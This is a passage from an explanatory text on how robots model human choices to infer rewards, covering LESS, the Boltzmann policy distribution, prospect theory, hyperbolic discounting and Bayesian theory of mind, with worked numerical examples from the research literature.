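Bobu and colleagues then simulated people who demonstrated paths past two objects under eight reward functions. Some chose by LESS and others by the Boltzmann formula, and the researchers used both models to infer the rewards behind all the demonstrations. On average, each model gave the true reward more probability when the simulated people had chosen by that model. This result alone doesn't favor LESS, so the case for it still depends on the online study, where people's choices were closer to LESS.

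The simulations also show that the Boltzmann formula, when it combines several demonstrations, wrongly gives the most weight to those with few similar alternatives. In one set, two paths passed close to the lower object, where there were many similar paths, while the others kept away from both objects and had few similar alternatives. The Boltzmann formula gave the two paths almost no weight and assigned a high probability to the person wanting to avoid both objects. LESS divided the probability between that preference and indifference to the lower object. The Boltzmann result happened to be correct, but it would have been wrong with equal confidence if the two paths had been the ones with few similar alternatives.

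A program can't list every path a real robot arm could take, so it estimates the denominators from a sample of paths, and the inferred reward may depend on which paths the sample contains. Bobu and colleagues had 12 people guide an arm holding a coffee mug in tasks such as keeping the mug away from a laptop, and repeated each inference with ten different samples. For single demonstrations in the laptop task, LESS gave more consistent answers than the Boltzmann formula with samples of up to 100 paths, and the two were equally consistent with 300 or more. But when the researchers pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, the Boltzmann formula was more consistent when the samples were smallest. They suspect that the same few isolated demonstrations dominated its answer every time. The researchers didn't know the participants' true rewards, so they could not check which model's answers were more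 accurate.

### The same detour every morning

LESS changes the probabilities of the options within a single choice, but it still models each choice as independent of earlier ones. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) illustrates the problem with a person who walks to work by one of three routes. Route A has a reward of 4, route B of 5 and route C of 1, and the robot knows these rewards. The person takes route A for four days. With β = 1, the Boltzmann formula gives route B a 72% probability on the fifth day, the same as on the first. It models the four choices of route A as unrelated mistakes, which together have a probability of about 0.5%. People repeat their choices, whether from muscle memory, a lasting bias or a lack of time to reconsider.

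Laidlaw and Dragan therefore apply the exponential to whole policies. Under their Boltzmann policy distribution, the probability density of a policy π is

p(π) proportional to exp(β J(π)),

where J(π) is the discounted reward that the person can expect from following π. She draws one policy and keeps to it, and the robot works out which one by Bayes' rule. In the route example, a policy consists of three probabilities, such as taking A nine days in ten and B otherwise. If the robot has no other reason to favour one policy over another, it gives route A a probability of 35% on the first day. Each trip along A then shifts weight towards policies that favour A, and the prediction rises to 52%, 62%, 68% and, for the fifth day, 73%. The designer can also give extra initial weight to policies that nearly always take the same action in the same state, as Laidlaw and Dragan do in their main experiments.

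Larger tasks have too many policies for this calculation, because each policy needs action probabilities for every state. Laidlaw and Dragan approximate the distribution with a neural network that takes the current state and a list of random numbers, z, and returns action probabilities. Each value of z gives a complete policy. They train the network to produce policies that earn a high reward and differ from one another. Since variety is hard to measure directly, a second network learns to distinguish the generated policies from random ones, and the first network receives a penalty when the two kinds are easy to tell apart. Training requires the reward function but no data from people. In a small apple-picking task, one number in z came to control which way the agent goes around an obstacle on the way out, and another came to control its direction on the way back.

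The robot updates its probabilities for z after each of the person's actions and averages the predictions of the policies that remain plausible. Laidlaw and Dragan approximated this calculation directly, using a separate bell curve for each number in z. They also trained a sequence model on 50,000 simulated episodes to predict the next action from everything that had happened so far, and it predicted real players better than the direct approximation did.

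### Predicting and assisting Overcooked players

The players were pairs of people in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup. In all three kitchen layouts, Boltzmann rationality predicted the players' next actions no better than random guessing. The policy distribution did nearly as well as a behavioural-cloning model trained on other recordings of human play, although it learned only from the current episode, which lasted about three minutes. When a player kept making the same inefficient move in the same situation, the policy distribution learned to predict that move, while Boltzmann rationality kept predicting a different one.

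These scores depend heavily on players standing still, which made up most of the recorded actions. A version that had no information about the reward and only adapted random policies to the player scored about as well as the policy distribution. When Laidlaw and Dragan left out those actions, that version did poorly and Boltzmann rationality did better than before. The policy distribution still predicted better than both, though it picked the right action slightly less often than cloning did.

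To test how useful each human model is for assistance, Laidlaw and Dragan trained artificial partners with simulated players from that model. They then paired the partners with a policy cloned from separate recordings, rather than with a real person. Partners trained with the policy distribution scored higher than those trained with Boltzmann rationality in every layout, and came close to those trained with a cloned model. Partners that could remember the player's earlier actions did no better than those that couldn't, perhaps because they are harder to train, so the experiment does not show that adapting to someone's habits improves assistance.

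### Does better prediction mean better inference?

Laidlaw and Dragan argue that if Boltzmann rationality can't explain people's behaviour when the reward is known, it can't recover the right reward from behaviour alone, and that a model that predicts behaviour better should also infer rewards better. They left testing this to future work. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, designed a similar test for a model in which β varies from state to state, but did not run it.

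Suppose the robot in the route example no longer knows the rewards and considers two possibilities, the true rewards of 4 for A and 5 for B, or the same numbers swapped. Four trips along A favour the swapped rewards by 55 to 1 under Boltzmann rationality, but by only 1.8 to 1 under the policy distribution. The policy distribution still favours the wrong rewards, but a robot using it would have good reason to ask the person before planning her route.

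This caution also keeps the robot from becoming confident when she really does prefer A. The policy distribution again gives that preference odds of only 1.8 to 1, and the odds never exceed 2.7 to 1, however often she repeats the trip. After four trips, the robot predicts A for the fifth day with a probability of 73% under one set of rewards and 77% under the other, so another trip along A barely helps it tell which set is correct. To learn more, the robot would have to see her choose in other situations.

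A model can predict a person's actions badly and still infer the correct reward. Suppose the person takes route B every day. Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 wrongly predicts that she will take another route on 28% of days, yet after four days it favours the correct rewards by 55 to 1. Ramachandran and Amir's method also worked on simulated experts who did not follow the Boltzmann formula. Prediction errors do the most harm when the person's mistakes look like the choices of someone with a different objective.

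Good prediction does not guarantee good inference. The cloned model predicted Overcooked players at least as well as the policy distribution did, but it contains no reward function, so it cannot be used to infer one. A model used for inference must also make different predictions for different rewards. The Overcooked experiments used only the true reward, so they did not test this.

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) study how errors in a robot's model of a person affect the reward it infers. For tasks with continuous actions, they prove that the person's behaviour can be arbitrarily close to the model while the inferred reward is far from the true one. The proof changes the person's choices at exactly the actions the robot observed, which is unlikely in practice. Under a smoothness condition that rules this out, they prove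 that the expected squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the average mismatch between the model and the person. Improving the model therefore lowers the limit on the error, though the error itself may not fall with every improvement. This second proof also assumes a model in which each action depends only on the current state and the reward, so it does not cover a robot that uses the policy distribution to learn a person's habits as it goes.

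## Biases in how people weigh risk and time

In some situations, most people repeatedly pick the worse of two options. The Boltzmann formula cannot describe this behavior, because it always makes the better option at least as likely to be chosen. Errors that recur in the same direction are called systematic biases, and they do not average out however long the robot watches.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) gives the example of a graduate student finishing a paper. A robot that assumes noisy rationality can't tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish later. People tend to underestimate how long tasks take, and a robot whose human model includes this tendency can correct for it. Psychologists and economists have developed formulas that describe the direction of people's biases about risk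 and delay, and researchers have built those formulas into human models.

### Gains, losses and small chances

For risk, the best-known formula is cumulative prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, proposed as a description of how people choose between gambles. It changes both the values and the probabilities that go into the average of expected utility theory. A person values gains and losses relative to a reference point, such as what she has now, and the value of an amount x is

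v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain, and v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for a loss.

The exponent makes each additional dollar count for slightly less. The factor 2.25 expresses loss aversion. A $100 gain has a value of about 58, and a $100 loss has a value of about −129.

The person also replaces each probability p with a decision weight,

w(p) = p^η / (p^η + (1 − p)^η)^(1/η),

where η is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. For a 5% chance of a gain, the numerator is 0.161 and the denominator is 1.222, so the chance counts as about 13%. A 95% chance counts as only 79%. If a gamble has several possible gains, the weight of each one is w for the chance of doing at least that well, minus w for the chance of doing better.

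The parameters are medians from 25 graduate students, who spent three one-hour sessions choosing between gambles and sure amounts. The median student valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14, almost three times its average payoff, and a 95% chance at $78. The formula gives $10 and $77, so it understates how much the students valued the 5% chance. The pattern reverses for losses. The median student would rather lose a sure $8 than face a 5% chance of losing $100, but would take a 95% chance of losing $100 over a sure loss of $90. Twenty-two of the 25 students showed the full pattern of gambling on unlikely gains and likely losses and playing safe on likely gains and unlikely losses. The students typically wanted a prize of at least $61 to accept a coin toss that could lose them $25.

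### A robot that expects caution

*When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) puts these two functions inside the Boltzmann formula. The value of an action becomes the sum of v(x) over its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its decision weight, and β works as before. One of the paper's examples is an autonomous car that wants to turn left while another car approaches a yellow light. If the autonomous car wrongly predicts that the other driver will stop, the two cars may collide.

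Kwon and colleagues asked 30 people online whether they would stop or accelerate at a light that might turn red. Participants imagined returning a rental car, with a $500 ticket for running a red light and a smaller fine for being late. Most people stopped when the light turned red 95% of the time, which was the better choice. Most also stopped when it turned red only 5% of the time, even though accelerating was better on average. The researchers fitted a risk-aware model and a noisy-rationality model to the answers and measured the relative entropy between predicted and actual choices, where lower is better. The average logarithm of the relative entropy was −5.7 for the risk-aware model and −3.3 for noisy rationality, an elevenfold difference if the logarithms are natural. The two models did equally well in the 95% condition, so all of the improvement came from the 5% condition.

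In this comparison, the researchers scored both models on the same answers they had used to fit them, which favours the risk-aware model because it has five more parameters. It can predict a majority for either option. When most people choose the cautious option, noisy rationality fits best with β set to 0, which gives both options equal probability. In a simulated follow-up, the risk-aware model also fitted reckless drivers who accelerated towards a light that nearly always turned red. So the study shows that noisy rationality is too narrow, but not that drivers weigh probabilities in the way the formula describes.

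In a better test, reported in an appendix, 17 people played two maze games without knowing which of two sets of rewards applied. The researchers fitted each model to a person's moves in one game and used it to predict that person's moves in the other. The risk-aware model predicted better overall. In the second game, 12 of the 17 gave up a sure 2 points for a 5% chance of 25, which is consistent with overweighting small chances.

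### Stacking cups with a robot arm

Kwon and colleagues also tested whether the model helps a robot plan. A person and a robot arm built a tower from five cups. A stable tower took more effort but always stood, and earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it averaged 21 points. Noisy rationality therefore predicts that people will build the unstable tower at least half the time. But in an online survey of 50 people, a clear majority chose the stable one, and the Stanford AI Lab reports that 84% did so in preliminary studies.

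Ten people then built towers with the real robot, and 75% of their towers were the stable kind. When the robot used the noisily rational model, it often reached for the cup the person wanted and had to plan a new movement. With the risk-aware model, it avoided that cup. The human-robot pairs also finished sooner, the arm travelled a shorter distance, and participants rated the work as more efficient. Their general preference for the risk-aware robot was not quite statistically significant, and each person built only one scored tower with each version.

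It is less clear that prospect theory explains the caution. With Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters, the unstable tower has a value of 15.7 and the stable one 14.0, so the model would predict that people choose the unstable tower. The prediction reverses if the builder treats the sure 20 points as already hers. A collapse is then a loss of 20, success is a gain of 85, and the gamble has a value of about −8, against 0 for playing safe. Tversky and Kahneman concede that there is no formal theory of how people frame a choice, so a designer has to guess the reference point or fit parameters that compensate for not knowing it. A slightly wrong belief about the odds would also explain the result. The online participants learned the odds from five videos of unstable towers, of which one stood, and anyone who put the chance of success below 19% would expect more points from the stable tower.

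The robot in these studies already had the value and probability of each outcome. It used prospect theory as a forward model to predict people's actions and did not infer their objectives.

### Inferring risk attitude and objective together

Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, infer how people weigh risk from how they act. They replace the average cost of an action with a risk measure, a function that turns an uncertain cost into a single number. One such measure is the average cost over a chosen share of cases, starting from the worst. Suppose a manoeuvre has a 20% chance of costing 10 and otherwise costs nothing. Its average cost is 2, but the average over the worst half of cases is 4, and over the worst fifth it is 10. Different shares can describe people ranging from those who go by averages to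 those who consider only the worst case.

Singh and colleagues use a broader class, the coherent risk measures, which includes this one. Someone who follows a coherent risk measure acts as if she considered a set of probability distributions and judged each action by the one that made it look worst. The algorithm estimates both this set and the weights in the cost function from demonstrations.

Ten people in a driving simulator followed an erratic car as closely as they could without hitting it. The researchers trained two models, one based on average cost and one with a risk measure, on one minute of each person's driving and tested them on another. For one cautious driver, who stayed about six car lengths behind, the risk model's errors in predicted distance and speed were 22% and 23% lower than the average-cost model's. The lead car braked in 30% of its manoeuvres, but this driver acted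 as if the probability of braking were between 50% and 85%. The two models inferred almost the same cost weights for this driver, so the improvement came from the risk measure. The risk measure made little difference for drivers who acted on average cost.

### Why plans reverse

The second family of biases concerns delay. Discounting by a constant factor γ per step, as in the models so far, is called exponential. Many experiments on people and other animals fit hyperbolic discounting better, in which a reward r that lies D days away is worth

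r / (1 + kD),

where k sets how steeply value falls. Take k = 1 per day and a choice between 10 today and 15 tomorrow. The first is worth 10 and the second 7.5, so the person takes the 10. Now move both rewards ten days into the future. The 10 is worth 10/11, or 0.91, and the 15 is worth 15/12, or 1.25, so she prefers to wait for the 15. When the tenth day comes, she changes her mind and takes the 10.

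Under exponential discounting, this reversal can't happen. The later reward is worth 1.5γ times the earlier one no matter how far away the two rewards are, so the person either always waits or never does. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that exponential discounting is the only kind that rules out such reversals.

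A person's behaviour then depends on whether she expects her preferences to change. In an example from Skalse and Abate, buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step after that has a reward of 30. With k = 1 per step, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so it beats going home, which is worth 0. Once she is at the gym, however, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is now better. A naive person doesn't foresee this change, so she buys the membership and never exercises. A sophisticated person foresees it and doesn't buy. Skalse and Abate also describe a resolute person, who sticks to the original plan and exercises.

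All three have the same reward function and discount rate. A robot that assumes consistent planning could easily infer, from seeing the sophisticated person walk past the gym, that she doesn't care about fitness.

### Doughnuts on the way to the café

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a program that infers preferences from this kind of behaviour. In their example, Alice walks through a small grid of streets to find something to eat. The shortest route to a vegetarian café passes a doughnut shop, and she stops there. Another branch was closer to her starting point, so she would have gone there if she had only wanted a doughnut. Her route makes sense if she is naive and set out for the café, then gave in when the doughnuts were near. Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated, and takes a longer route to the café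 that avoids the temptation.

Evans and colleagues model both naive and sophisticated people using the Boltzmann formula with hyperbolically discounted values. Each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so a doughnut can be pleasant at first and regrettable afterwards. A naive person assumes that her later self will weigh the options as she does now, while a sophisticated person works out what she will prefer when she gets there.

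The program starts with a uniform prior over the rewards, the person's beliefs, the discount rate k, the rationality parameter β and whether the person is consistent, naive or sophisticated, then computes their joint posterior. From Alice's walk, it infers that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she values the café more than the doughnut shop, because she set out for it, but not by enough to resist the doughnuts.

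With several observations, the program can infer a preference that counting choices would miss. In one set of three trips, the person ended up at the doughnut shop twice and took Beth's long way round to the café once. The program put the probability that the person preferred the café at 59%. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for doughnuts and has to treat the detour as noise.

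Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with human judgements. One group of 120 people knew that the walker had accurate information and had previously preferred the café. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. Another 71 people, who didn't have that background, more often suggested that the walker didn't know what was open or preferred one branch to the other. The program also ranked these explanations above temptation, because temptation produces such routes only for a narrow range of rewards.

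For the set of three trips, 54% of 50 people thought the person preferred the café, close to the program's 59%. But the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, so the result is also compatible with an even split. No one could check who was right, because the walkers were fictional. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human opinion.

### The planned tea and the coffee

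The woman in the kitchen who planned on tea and took coffee fits the same model. Suppose she gains 10 from coffee immediately but loses 12 eight hours later through lost sleep, while tea gives her 5 with no later loss. Without discounting, tea is worth 5 and coffee is worth −2. With k = 1 per hour, eight hours before the evening drink, she values tea at 5/9 = 0.56 and coffee at 10/9 − 12/17 = 0.41, so she plans on tea. At the cupboard, tea is worth 5 and coffee is worth 10 − 12/9 = 8.7, so she takes coffee, and will do so every evening. A robot that assumes noisy rationality and consistent discounting, and ignores her morning plans, will become more certain each day that she wants coffee.

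The model explains her choice of coffee better than it explains which door she opened first. With these numbers, her preference switches almost five hours before the drink, so she would have walked past the tea. The switch would come between the two cupboards only if the rewards were finely balanced. A robot that saw only this one walk should therefore give substantial probability to other explanations, such as a slip or a false belief about where the coffee was. It would learn more from choices she makes in advance. If she asks in the morning for the coffee to be out of reach by evening, she is behaving like Beth, which a preference for coffee doesn't explain.

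### What the reward could still be

A robot can't always recover what a person wants, even if it knows exactly how she discounts future rewards. Skalse and Abate analyse noisily rational versions of the naive, sophisticated and resolute person, and assume the observer knows the policy, β and the discount function. They restrict most of the analysis to tasks that end after a limited number of steps, because hyperbolic discounting can otherwise give infinite total rewards. For the naive and sophisticated versions, they prove that two reward functions lead to the same behaviour exactly when, in each state, the values they give to an action differ by the same amount for every action. This is because the Boltzmann formula depends only on differences between the values of the available actions.

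This ambiguity also exists under exponential discounting, where it doesn't affect which policy is optimal in the same task. Under hyperbolic discounting, it matters once the robot plans more patiently than the person does. Suppose a drink gives a reward of 10 now and −12 one step later. With k = 1 per step, it is worth 10 − 12/2 = 4, the same as a drink that gives 4 now and nothing later. If declining is worth 0, the person accepts either drink with the same probability, so the robot can't tell from her choices which rewards are hers. With exponential discounting at γ = 0.9, the first drink is worth −0.8 and the second is still worth 4, so a robot planning this way on her behalf should refuse the first and accept the second.

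Skalse and Abate prove that in nearly every task of this kind, and for any true reward, another reward leads to the same behaviour under the person's discounting but has a different optimal policy under exponential discounting. The only exception is when both kinds of discounting shrink the next step's reward by the same factor. The result holds for all three versions of the person, however much data the robot has.

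Further assumptions can reduce the ambiguity. If the woman has to commit to the drink one step in advance, it is worth 10/2 − 12/3 = 1 to her under the first reward and 4/2 = 2 under the second. With β = 1, she would accept it with a probability of 73% under the first and 88% under the second, so an observer could tell the two rewards apart from her advance choices. This works only if the drink gives her the same rewards whether she chooses it in advance or on the spot. The theorem lets the reward vary freely at every step, whereas Evans and colleagues assume that a restaurant is worth the same on every trip, which is partly why they can learn more.

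### Is loss aversion a mistake?

A robot that has detected a bias must still decide whether to correct for it. One view is that it should correct for loss aversion, which is a mistake because it depends on how someone describes the choice. Tversky and Kahneman asked students to compare an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50 with an even chance of losing $50 or winning a larger prize. To accept the extra $30 of possible loss, the median student wanted the prize to rise by $62. When the researchers added $70 to all the original amounts, so that nobody could lose anything, a rise of $29 was enough to offset the same $30 difference. Someone who cared only about how much money she ended up with would be unlikely to change her answer so much because of an added $70. On this view, the robot should remove the factor of 2.25 before it infers her objective, and should help her take good gambles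 that she would otherwise turn down.

The other answer is that aversion to loss is part of what she wants. Breaking a glass may upset her more than getting a new one pleases her, and a robot that ignored this would not be serving her. Singh and colleagues treat a driver's attitude to risk as something for the robot to learn and imitate. The axioms behind their risk measures were an attempt to define rational risk assessment, and they allow a great deal of caution. In the cup-stacking study, the experimenters measured success in points, but participants may also have disliked watching a tower fall. They had ten practice rounds to find out how often that happened, and still mostly built the stable tower.

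A person's choices can't show whether her loss aversion is a mistake or part of her objective, because a planner that multiplies losses by 2.25 and a reward function that does the same predict identical behaviour. This is one case of a more general limit on what behaviour can reveal. But how a robot should help her depends on which is true. Suppose we ignore the other parts of prospect theory, and the robot can accept, on her behalf, an even chance of winning $40 or losing $25. If loss aversion is a mistake, the gamble is worth $7.50 on average and the robot should accept. If it is part of her objective, the loss counts as $56.25, so the gamble is worth about −$8 and the robot should decline.

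Kwon and colleagues call the safe choice suboptimal, but their robot still helps people build the stable tower. This is a sensible compromise while the person leads and the robot follows, but it gives no guidance when the robot has to choose for the person. The same problem arises when preferences change over time. Skalse and Abate point out that there is then no longer an unambiguous sense in which one policy is better than another. Evans and colleagues define a person's preferences as her undiscounted rewards, which favors the woman's earlier plan to have tea over what she wants when she reaches the cupboard.

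Asking her may not resolve it either. *How Much Risk are Humans Willing to Take When Interacting With Robots?*, a UC San Diego paper presented at a robotics conference in 2024, describes an online experiment in which people underestimated how much risk they were willing to take. When what a person says about risk differs from what she does, the robot again has to decide which to rely on.

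## False beliefs, missing knowledge and theory of mind

People also take detours because they lack information. If the woman in the kitchen wants coffee and thinks it is in the near cupboard, it makes sense for her to open that cupboard. Her choice looks like a mistake only to an observer who knows the coffee is elsewhere. A robot that assumes she shares its knowledge has to explain the detour as noise, or as a sign that she wants something else. A robot can do better by inferring both what she believes and what she wants.

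### Acting on a belief state

An ordinary MDP assumes that the person always knows the current state. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) drops this assumption. It adds a set of observations and, for each state s, the probability O(o | s) of making observation o there. The person sees only the observations, so she keeps a belief state b, which gives a probability to every state the world might be in. After she takes action a and observes o, Bayes' rule gives her new belief:

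b′(s′) is proportional to O(o | s′) × Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s),

where the sum runs over every state s that the world might have been in before. Suppose she gives a 20% probability to the coffee being in the near cupboard. Through the frosted door she glimpses a brown packet, which she would see 80% of the time if the coffee were there and 30% of the time if the tea were. Her probability rises to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.24), or 40%.

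A policy in a POMDP chooses an action for each belief state. Say she wants coffee and is at the near cupboard. Opening a door takes 1 unit of effort, walking from one cupboard to the other takes 3, and b is now the probability that the coffee is near. If she tries the near cupboard first, her expected effort is 1 + 4(1 − b). If she tries the far one first, it is 4 + 4b, because she may have to come back. Trying the near cupboard first takes less effort on average whenever b is above 1/8, so someone who is 80% sure that the coffee is in the far cupboard should still look in the near one first. A robot that sees her do so can't conclude that she made a mistake, or that she expected to find the coffee there.

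### Two drinks and two beliefs

To infer beliefs and desires together, the robot gives a probability to each pair of the two. Suppose she wants either tea or coffee, and is sure that the coffee is in one particular cupboard and the tea in the other. As before, the right cupboard is worth 2 more to her than the wrong one and β = 1, so she goes to the cupboard where she expects her drink 88% of the time. Once she looks inside the near cupboard and sees tea, she knows where both drinks are, whatever she believed before. If the robot starts with equal probabilities for the four pairs, it ends up with these:

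| She wants | She first thinks the coffee is in | After she opens the near cupboard | After she walks on to the far one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | The near cupboard | 44.0% | 77.6% |
| Coffee | The far cupboard | 6.0% | 10.5% |
| Tea | The near cupboard | 6.0% | 1.4% |
| Tea | The far cupboard | 44.0% | 10.5% |

After seeing her reach for the first door, the robot can't tell whether she is a well-informed tea drinker or a misinformed coffee drinker. It still gives each drink a 50% probability, and seeing her reach for that door many more times wouldn't change this unless it also saw what she did next. Her reaction to the tea distinguishes the two cases, because only someone who wants coffee has a reason to walk on.

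Two explanations remain tied even then. She may have wanted coffee, known where it was and opened the wrong door by mistake, or she may have wanted tea, found it and then walked away from it by mistake. Each explanation requires one mistake, so each gets 10.5%.

A robot that assumes she knows where everything is considers only the two rows in which her belief is right. It puts the probability that she wants tea at 88% after the first door, then returns to 50% when she walks on, because one action suggests tea and the other suggests coffee. The robot that allows for false beliefs puts coffee at 88%. This advantage depends on the prior. If the robot starts 90% sure that she knows her kitchen, it ends with only a 64% probability that she wants coffee and a 29% probability that she has a false belief.

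The same calculation works for longer sequences. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives the posterior over a person's goal and her whole history of beliefs, with one factor for each action she takes, each change in the world and each change in her beliefs. The program in the paper covers a simpler case, in which the person knows the world perfectly and the observer may not. It lists every combination of goal and starting state, and multiplies the weight of each by the probability of each observed action.

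### From mazes to food trucks

Cognitive scientists have built models of how people make such inferences about one another. According to Ho and Griffiths, these models can guide engineers in building the same ability into machines and help them predict how people will interpret a robot's movements.

*Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) began with how people infer goals alone. Sixteen people watched a dot move through simple mazes with three marked goals and rated how likely each goal was. The model works out the shortest route to each goal, counting a diagonal step as √2 times as long as a straight one. It assumes that the agent tends to choose shorter routes, with some randomness, and uses Bayes' rule to infer how likely each goal is. In some mazes, a gap in a wall gave a short cut to goal B. When the dot went round the wall, people rated B as less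 likely than when there was no gap. The model did too, because an agent heading for B would have used the short cut.

The most successful version let the agent change its goal on the way. Its predictions correlated at 0.97 with people's ratings, compared with 0.82 for a version with one fixed goal. But a rule of thumb that the agent wants whatever it last moved towards reached 0.96. The changing-goal version did clearly better than this rule only in a small set of cases where the last step fitted two goals equally well and the earlier path favoured one. The agent could see everything in all these mazes, so the experiments could not involve false beliefs.

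*Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) extended the approach to infer beliefs and desires together. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) tested a model of this kind using an animation of a student looking for lunch. Three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, sometimes visit a campus that has only two parking spots. The student leaves his office and sees the Korean truck in the near spot. He walks past it and round a building, sees the Lebanese truck in the far spot, and turns back to the Korean truck. People who watched the animation judged that he liked Mexican food best and Lebanese least, and that he had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building. They could not have inferred this by considering only visible goals, because the Mexican truck never appears.

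The forward model has three stages. The student perceives everything in his line of sight. He updates his beliefs about which truck is where by Bayes' rule. Then he plans, trading the value of each truck against a small cost for every step, and picks actions by the Boltzmann formula. For a single action a, the observer's posterior is

P(b₀, b₁, d, o, s | a) is proportional to P(a | b₁, d) × P(b₁ | o, b₀) × P(o | s) × P(b₀, d, s).

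Here s is the situation, o is what the student sees, b₀ and b₁ are his beliefs before and after seeing it, and d is his desires, the value he places on each truck. The first three factors correspond to planning, belief updating and perception. The last factor is the observer's prior, which is roughly uniform over a grid of possible beliefs and desires. For a whole walk, the model repeats the calculation at each step, letting the beliefs change but keeping the desires fixed.

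The formula explains the judgement about Mexican food as follows. Walking past the Korean truck takes effort, so the student must have hoped for something better, either the Lebanese truck or the Mexican one. He turns back when he sees the Lebanese truck, so he probably didn't want Lebanese food. The remaining explanation is that he wanted Mexican food and thought the Mexican truck might be there.

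The robot can learn much less from the walk about how strongly he wanted it. Suppose that the effort of looking behind the building lowers his utility by 10, whatever he finds there. If he thinks there is a 25% chance of the Mexican truck and values it 60 more than the Korean one, he expects to gain 15 by looking, or 5 after subtracting the effort. If he thinks the chance is 75% and values it only 20 more, he expects the same gain. The Boltzmann formula therefore gives the detour the same probability in both cases, and the robot can't tell whether he strongly prefers the Mexican truck but doubts it is there, or mildly prefers it and expects to find it. Knowing what he had heard about the trucks that morning would help the robot decide.

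### How well the model matched people's judgements

In the first experiment, 16 people rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 scenarios. In the second, 176 people saw only the path of someone looking for his favourite open food cart, and had to infer where three carts stood. Baker and colleagues compared the full model with three alternatives. In the true-belief model, the walker knows where everything is. In the no-cost model, walking takes no effort. The motion rule leaves out mental states and predicts ratings from whether the walker moves towards each spot. The table gives each model's correlation with people's average ratings.

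| Model | Desires | Initial beliefs | Location of the carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| True belief | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| No cost | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion rule | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

A model that leaves out the walker's false beliefs unsurprisingly fails to predict people's ratings of what he believed. It also predicts their ratings of what he wanted less accurately, which matters more for a robot.

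In the first experiment, the motion rule predicted belief ratings as well as the full model did. Baker and colleagues point out that the rule's predictions fell into two clusters with little variation inside each, and the rule needed ten weights fitted to the ratings for the first experiment and 48 for the second. Even so, the belief ratings in the first experiment provide little evidence for the full model over a simple rule. The case for the full model rests on the desire ratings and the second experiment.

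Even the figure for desires needs careful interpretation, because the 73 scenarios belong to just seven types, such as "checks the far spot and returns". Once the researchers controlled for type, the model's predictions for individual scenarios had almost no correlation with people's desire ratings. People's ratings barely changed with the exact layout, so the model mainly had to get seven average patterns right. The researchers had also removed five scenarios in which no rational walker would have taken the path shown.

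The second experiment also matters for robots because it shows that people use other people's actions to learn about the world. If the woman opens the near cupboard, looks in and walks on, a robot that knows she wants coffee can conclude, without seeing inside, that the cupboard has none.

As in Evans and colleagues' study, the walkers were fictional, so nobody could check whether the inferences were correct. The experiments show that people's inferences about others roughly match this model's. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may plan efficiently when they walk towards food, in which case the inferences would tend to be true. They add that people could go wrong by assuming efficient planning where others do not act rationally. A robot that copied human theory of mind would then make the same mistakes.

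Each model also covers only particular agents in a particular task, such as a student choosing among food trucks. In *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody has yet built a probabilistic model of theory of mind itself. They propose representing the general theory as a small programming language, memo, with words such as "knows", "wants" and "thinks" that a modeller can combine to describe any number of people reasoning about one another. An engineer using it would still have to supply the facts about the kitchen, such as what she can see from the door. Other researchers train neural networks to make these inferences.

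### Effort as evidence of value

The no-cost model did badly because the effort people make is good evidence of how much they want something. Julian Jara-Ettinger and colleagues call the assumption that other people weigh an action's rewards against its costs, and choose the action with the best balance, the "naive utility calculus". It is naive in that ordinary people use it without training. An observer can use it to put bounds on how much someone wants a thing. If the woman crosses the kitchen, at a cost of 4, when the coffee is in the far cupboard, but goes without tea when the tea is there, then coffee is worth more than 4 to her and tea is worth less.

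This way of reasoning appears early in life. In 2017, Shari Liu and colleagues showed ten-month-old infants animations of a character that worked harder to reach one target than another, for example by jumping a higher barrier, and then chose between the two. Infants looked longer when it chose the target it had worked less hard to reach, which psychologists interpret as surprise. They did the same when the effort came from a wider gap or a steeper slope. The character had reached both targets equally often, so infants could not have formed this expectation from how often it reached each one. Looking times are an indirect measure, however, and the study did not test how accurately anyone can infer a real person's wishes from effort.

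### Wrong ideas about how a machine responds

A person may know where everything is and still be wrong about what her actions will do. Suppose she steers a robot arm with a joystick and thinks a full push moves the hand 5 cm, when it actually moves it 10 cm. She wants to reach a cup 5 cm away, so she pushes fully and overshoots. A program that assumes she understands the joystick will infer that she was aiming for a point 10 cm away.

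Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, model people who act sensibly according to a wrong idea of the transition probabilities. They write T for these internal probabilities, and define the value of an action as

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)], with V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a),

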